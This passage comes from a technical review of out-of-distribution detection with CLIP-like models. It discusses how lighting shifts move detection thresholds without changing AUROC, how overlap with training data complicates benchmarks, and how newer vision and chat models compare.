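| Unlisted animals caught | 60 | 60 |
| All alarms | 555 | 3,030 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 11% | 2% |

Before the change, a ranger finds an unlisted animal in about one alarm in nine. Afterwards, the ranger finds one in only one alarm in 50, and many people would stop checking. The example assumes that the detector still catches 60 of the 100 unlisted animals. Bad light would probably lower their scores too, so the detector might catch more. But even if it caught all 100, only 3% of the alarms would be for unlisted animals.

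This change can leave AUROC the same. If the scores of known and unlisted animals follow bell curves of equal width, the figures for familiar light correspond to an AUROC of 91% and an FPR95 of 40%. If the new light then lowers every score by 1.12 standard deviations, the old threshold accepts 70% of known animals, as in the table. But testing the detector on the new pictures alone would still give an AUROC of 91% and an FPR95 of 40%, because the gap between the two groups is the same as before.

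Pooling the two conditions in equal parts doesn't help much. AUROC falls by only three points, to about 88%, while false alarms rise sixfold. Pooling also lets the benchmark's threshold account for the dim pictures, which the operator's threshold did not. The pooled threshold rejects 5% of known animals overall, but 0.7% in familiar light and 9.3% in changed light. The single AUROC that Noda and colleagues report for each WILDS dataset could conceal a similar difference between familiar and new cameras.

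*The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) makes the same argument about classifiers in general: a model can have equally good AUROCs on validation and test data even though its outputs have shifted, so that the best threshold for one is wrong for the other. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, propose replacing AUROC with AUTC, which penalises a detector if the scores of known and unknown images lie close together. A wider gap makes a misplaced threshold less likely to cause errors. But if all scores fall by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, so a measure of separation can't detect the fall either.

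A threshold's false-alarm rate can also change when the pictures look the same as before. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that one threshold gives different false-alarm rates for different classes, so the overall rate changes with the mix of classes. If a detector wrongly rejects 2% of elephants and 20% of leopards, its overall rate is 5% when one known animal in six is a leopard and the rest are elephants, but 11% when half are leopards. Separate thresholds for each class reduce this problem, though they don't help when poor light lowers the scores of every class.

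The obvious remedy is to reset the threshold for each camera or season. When unlisted animals are rare, this doesn't require labels, because nearly all new pictures show known animals and the operator can flag the lowest-scoring 5% of them all. With the bell curves above, this produces 500 alarms in the changed light, of which about 58 are real, close to the original performance.

Resetting the threshold works only if the operator has enough pictures from each condition, and it fails if unknown images are common. About a third of iWildCam's pictures are empty frames, which Wilds-FS-X counts as unknown, so the operator would have to filter them out first. An AUROC averaged over all cameras doesn't measure false alarms at a fixed threshold or after a reset, but WILDS records which camera took each picture, so a researcher could measure both.

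### What is unknown to CLIP?

For CLIP-based detectors, Ming and colleagues deliberately define "unknown" as absent from the user's list of classes. This definition is workable, but it makes benchmark scores harder to interpret because CLIP has probably trained on thousands of captioned images of cheetahs and many photographs taken at night.

Nobody outside OpenAI can count the test images that CLIP trained on, because its 400 million training pairs are not public. With public collections, researchers can look for duplicates. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in ImageNet's validation set and in Places, so under the usual protocol a detector is supposed to accept one copy and reject the other. For CLIP, researchers have to use stand-ins such as LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024)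 finds that classes common in one large image-text collection tend to be common in the others. LAION is therefore a reasonable guide to how common a class such as cheetahs was in CLIP's training data, but not to whether CLIP trained on a particular test image.

What a model saw in training affects how well it classifies. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that how often a concept occurs in the training data predicts how well a model handles it. The relationship is log-linear, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as many examples. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) compared test images with their nearest neighbours in LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on images with closer neighbours, and the correlation was strong.

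The effect on detection is much less clear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* measured how far several datasets are from YFCC-15M, which it describes as 15 million of CLIP's training images, and found no clear correlation between this distance and detection performance. This is weak evidence against an effect, because 15 million images are less than 4% of CLIP's training data.

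In a broader comparison, Tu, Deng and Gedeon found that the source of the training data matters more than its size. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* tested 51 zero-shot models with MCM, using ImageNet as the known classes. Some models were trained on OpenAI's data and others on between 80 million and two billion image-text pairs from LAION. Among models trained on data from the same source, those that classified ImageNet more accurately were also better at detecting unknown images. At equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data generally detected unknown images better than those trained on LAION. Something in OpenAI's selection of images seems to help. It could be overlap with the test classes, cleaner captions or a different mix of subjects, but this comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

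Overlap could raise or lower detection scores. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, calls the problem "OOD information leakage" and describes two effects. CLIP may mistake an unknown object for a known class because of associations it has learned, which lowers the score. A detector that uses negative texts may also recognise the unknown object, which raises the score even if the detector can't handle anything new. For example, if NegLabel's word list included "cheetah", rejecting a cheetah would be ordinary classification with extra labels.

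A detector may reject cheetahs because CLIP learned to recognize them in training. That may be acceptable to a ranger, since the detector is as useful as one that rejects them for any other reason. The reason matters when somebody uses the benchmark score to predict performance on an animal with very few photographs on the web, or on a new type of sensor. A score from common web classes measures how well CLIP separates two lists of classes that were mostly in its training data.

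ImageNet-ES also cannot establish why a CLIP model copes with changed conditions. Its photographs are new, but they show older web pictures that CLIP may well have trained on. When OpenCLIP-H recognises a very dark capture, part of the reason could be that it memorised the original's composition, or that its two billion training images included many underexposed ones. Photographing new objects would rule out only the first explanation.

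The survey recommends testing on specialised images, such as tissue slides and satellite pictures, which presumably overlap less with CLIP's training data. However, the results of Ju and colleagues and of Noda and colleagues show that a general CLIP model often can't recognise the known classes in such images. A low AUROC may therefore reflect poor recognition of the known classes rather than a failure to detect unknown ones.

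Keser and colleagues argue that overlap with the models' training data did not inflate their results. DINOv2's training data included two of their driving datasets, but DINOv2 did worse than CLIP and Grounding DINO, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the good scores. It could still have lowered some scores, because a model trained on foggy streets might not flag them as unusual. The models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of overlap.

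A cleaner experiment would be to train two CLIP models on the same public data, except with every cheetah image removed for one of them, and compare how well they reject cheetahs. The same could be done with night photographs. None of these studies did this, probably because training CLIP models from scratch is expensive and finding every cheetah in a few hundred million images is difficult.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that a model trained on open web data has no definite list of classes, so nobody can say which ones are new to it. Their benchmark therefore counts an object as OOD if the picture gives only weak evidence for it, for example because it is small, unusual in shape or out of place. They estimate that such cases overlap by less than 5% with the training data of 49 out of 50 open models. But the benchmark selected these cases because CLIP and another image-text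 model, BLIP-2, matched them poorly to their labels. This guarantees that the objects are hard for models of this kind, but not that they are new to them.

### Old models and new ones

Most published scores for CLIP-based detectors, including those on Wilds-FS-X, come from CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized model from 2021. New papers still use it. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for it on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask a multimodal chat model to suggest what unknown images might show, but keep CLIP as the core of the detector. Using the same old model makes new detectors easy to compare with earlier ones, but only on a model that few people would choose today.

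Stronger models usually score higher on the standard tests. Lee and colleagues, who studied how noise and wording affect CLIP, found that larger or more recent image-text models generally detected unknown images better. Tu and colleagues also report a positive correlation between accuracy and detection. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports an even stronger relationship when using only CLIP's image features, with accuracy on known classes accounting for more than 92% of the variation in AUROC between CLIP models on each of four benchmarks.

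Switching to a better model can change which detector performs best. De la Jara and colleagues repeated their comparison with two newer image-text models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using five detectors that need no outside word list and 13 sets of known classes. Changing only the model changed the best detector on seven of the 13 sets. In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and dataset, the best detector stayed ahead in over 95% of resampled tests, so most of the wins were clear. A ranking based on CLIP ViT-B/16 is therefore a poor guide to which detector to use with SigLIP2, even for the same classes.

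Their own remedy is to stop relying on one score. The Complementary Evidence Guard converts a detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among known images, and keeps the lowest of the three:

S_guard(x) = min(U_detector(x), U_level(x), U_sharpness(x))

An image passes only if all three values look normal. Averaged over five tasks, this rule lowered MCM's FPR95 from 43% to 31% with CLIP, and by 14 and 9 points with SigLIP2 and PE-Core. It made five of the 15 results worse, all with the newer models. The known images used to set the percentiles came from the same datasets as the test images, so the experiment doesn't test a change in lighting after calibration. If poor light lowers one of the values for known animals, the rule could produce many false alarms, because a single low value is enough to reject an image.

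Detection tests have begun to include newer models that learn from images alone, such as Meta's DINOv3. The results don't show what a newer zero-shot detector would achieve, because DINOv3's image features can't be matched to class names on their own. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) compares 42 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and five sets of unknown images. Across 11 detection scores, AUROC ranged from 83% to 95% with DINOv3 and from 62% to 93% with CLIP ViT-B/16, so DINOv3's best result is only two points higher. A small transformer of an older design reached 97%, perhaps because it had learned from ImageNet's labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses DINOv3, in three sizes.

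Multimodal chat models could make a separate detector unnecessary, because a user can show one a picture and ask whether it contains any animal on a list. The available tests measure something slightly different. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) told chat models to choose from the ImageNet class names and counted how often they answered with something else. GPT-4o did so on 5% of the images and Qwen3-VL on 11%. The rates rose to 16% and 24% for the images that apparently show none of the ImageNet classes, but both models still named a listed class for most of these images. Because the models were told to choose from the list, these figures probably understate how often they would reject a picture if the prompt allowed it.

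Lin and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini and Qwen, whether a picture contained a given object. Accuracy was mostly 20 to 30 points lower on the hardest cases than on ordinary ones, and 26 points lower for GPT-4o. Two of the models missed more than half of the objects in the hardest cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on these cases by about ten points for Gemini and two versions of InternVL. The errors involved objects that were present and named in the question. They show that a chat model can fail to recognize familiar things from unusual views, but they don't show whether it would call a cheetah a leopard when "leopard" is the nearest option. GPT-4o is also from 2024, and the chat models of late 2026 are far more capable.

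None of these 2026 comparisons tests a newer model on unknown classes under a real change in lighting or camera. ImageNet-ES already contains the images needed for such a test. A researcher could show each image to a current chat model with a list of possible answers that omits some of the dataset's 200 classes and includes "none of these". For each exposure, the test would measure the share of known objects the model accepts and the share of unknown objects it rejects. Computing an AUROC would also require the model to state its confidence, because a plain answer gives no score to rank, but the two rates would be more useful to an operator.
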